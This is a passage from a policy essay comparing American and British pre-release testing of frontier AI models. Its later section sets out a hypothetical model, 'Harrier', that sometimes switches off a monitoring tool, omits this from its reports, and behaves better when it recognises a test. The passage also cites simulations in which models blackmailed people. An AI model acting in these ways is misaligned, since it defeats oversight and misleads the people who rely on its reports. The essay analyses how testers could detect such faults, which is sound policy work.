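*Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the delay of GPT-5.6, raises the same fear, that an increasingly authoritarian government will be tempted to shape how models describe the world.

China's example shows that government oversight can extend to a model's political opinions, but China had no independent courts or free press to slow this down. In the United States, the known interventions have all concerned hacking or encryption, and there is no public evidence that officials have demanded changes to a model's political opinions. But the administration has asked CAISI to score Chinese models on political content, so the tests needed for such demands already exist. A law limiting reviews to listed dangers, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, would guard against such demands better than a general assurance.

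Loesel supports some forms of testing. In a piece published on 7 May, he said CAISI should continue its voluntary evaluations and endorsed a proposal by Ball and Kevin Frazier for developers to share models with new abilities a few weeks before release. A month later, the government showed how quickly threats can be added to a voluntary arrangement, which is a problem for his preferred solution too.

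Another objection concerns competition. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today* predicted in June that release controls would tear apart the Western AI industry while Chinese developers closed the gap. It also predicted that American open-source developers would face the same standards as OpenAI without the benefits of being a government partner. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, said that the United States now restricts its frontier models more than China restricts its own.

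The delays in June were short compared with the American lead. Fable 5 was unavailable for under three weeks and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted about two, while AISI put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking. Delays that short cost developers money but do not erase the lead. The objection would be much stronger if every new model had to wait three months. The prediction about open-source developers has not come true so far, because the August framework excludes open-weight models.

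*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws for frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A regulator would then assess whether a company manages its risks well, without having to rule on each product. One big advantage over both national systems is that a company's duties would also apply to models it uses internally and never releases. California's SB 53 already works partly this way.

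Testers would still have to try the models, because a company can describe excellent procedures and follow them badly. The draft Great American AI Act would give much of that work to private auditors. Transformer explains that large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, and that CAISI, which would move out of NIST, would license and supervise the auditors. But under this plan too, developers could ignore the advice they received.

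### One model, two systems

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model called Harrier and plans to release it on 1 March 2027. Harrier can take over a small company network by itself about half the time. In 2% of long tasks, it also does something its instructions forbid, such as switching off a monitoring tool, and leaves this out of its report to the person in charge.

From November the company uses Harrier for its own research, and the model has access to the company's own code and computers. During those months, neither country's testers see it unless the company offers it. California's law would require a large developer to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, but the state has no power to test the model.

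In January the company asks the US government whether Harrier counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA runs its classified benchmark, and Harrier very probably crosses the threshold. The agencies get access to the model for up to 30 days, and then approved partners use it to find and repair flaws in their software. If officials are still worried, they can ask for a limited launch, and what happened to Anthropic gives the company a reason to agree. The American system therefore identifies the hacking risk and has a good chance of reducing it.

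It could easily miss the other fault. The order does not require the NSA to measure whether a model obeys its supervisors. Somebody reading the logs might notice that Harrier had switched off a monitor, but no published rule covers what should happen next. CAISI's staff have searched logs for cheating and know how to look for such behaviour, but CAISI has published no dedicated test for it.

The NSA might even adopt Harrier for its own analysts. When Anthropic tested 16 frontier models from several developers in simulated workplaces, most showed some tendency to blackmail people, and in other set-ups some leaked confidential information. According to an essay in Lawfare, a publication on security law and policy, this behaviour matters most in institutions such as intelligence agencies, which use AI to help decide what their information means as well as to find it. A score for hacking ability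 would not show the NSA whether an assistant edits its own reports.

AISI, meanwhile, needs the company's consent and at least Washington's tolerance. If either is missing, it first meets Harrier on 1 March, along with every paying customer. If it gets the model in January, it will find the hacking ability within days on its simulated networks. Its chance of finding the unreliability depends on how many times it can run the test. If a fault appears in a share *r* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

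*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

With *r* at 2%, ten runs give AISI only an 18% chance of seeing the fault, and 150 runs give it a 95% chance. Those figures assume that Harrier behaves the same in tests as in real use. If it recognises three out of four runs as tests and never shows the fault in those, the rate at which the fault appears in testing falls to 0.5%. AISI would then have about a 53% chance of seeing it in 150 runs, and would need roughly 600 runs for a 95% chance. Each run is a long task whose log somebody may have to read, so a tester with two weeks could well miss the fault. Because AISI is looking for the fault, it is still far more likely than the NSA to find it.

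Suppose AISI finds a problem and tells the company in February. If more training would fix it in two weeks, the company will probably do the training. If a fix would take six months, the company can add a warning to the system card and launch on time. AISI could alert the prime minister or publish its findings, but no British official could stop the release.

AISI could also tell CAISI. The two systems might then work together, since British testers would have found the fault and the US government could delay the launch. Yet American officials have no agreed threshold for unreliability, and CAISI would have to persuade the same advisers who paid little attention to its tests in June. They would more likely focus on the hacking. The company would add a filter for dangerous requests, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, and officials would allow the launch. The filter would block many requests to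 attack a hospital, but it would not stop Harrier from switching off a monitor while doing ordinary work there.

If Harrier had been just as unreliable but mediocre at hacking, the company would have had no reason to ask the NSA about it. The American 30-day review would not have started, and AISI's test would have been the only government one designed to find the fault.
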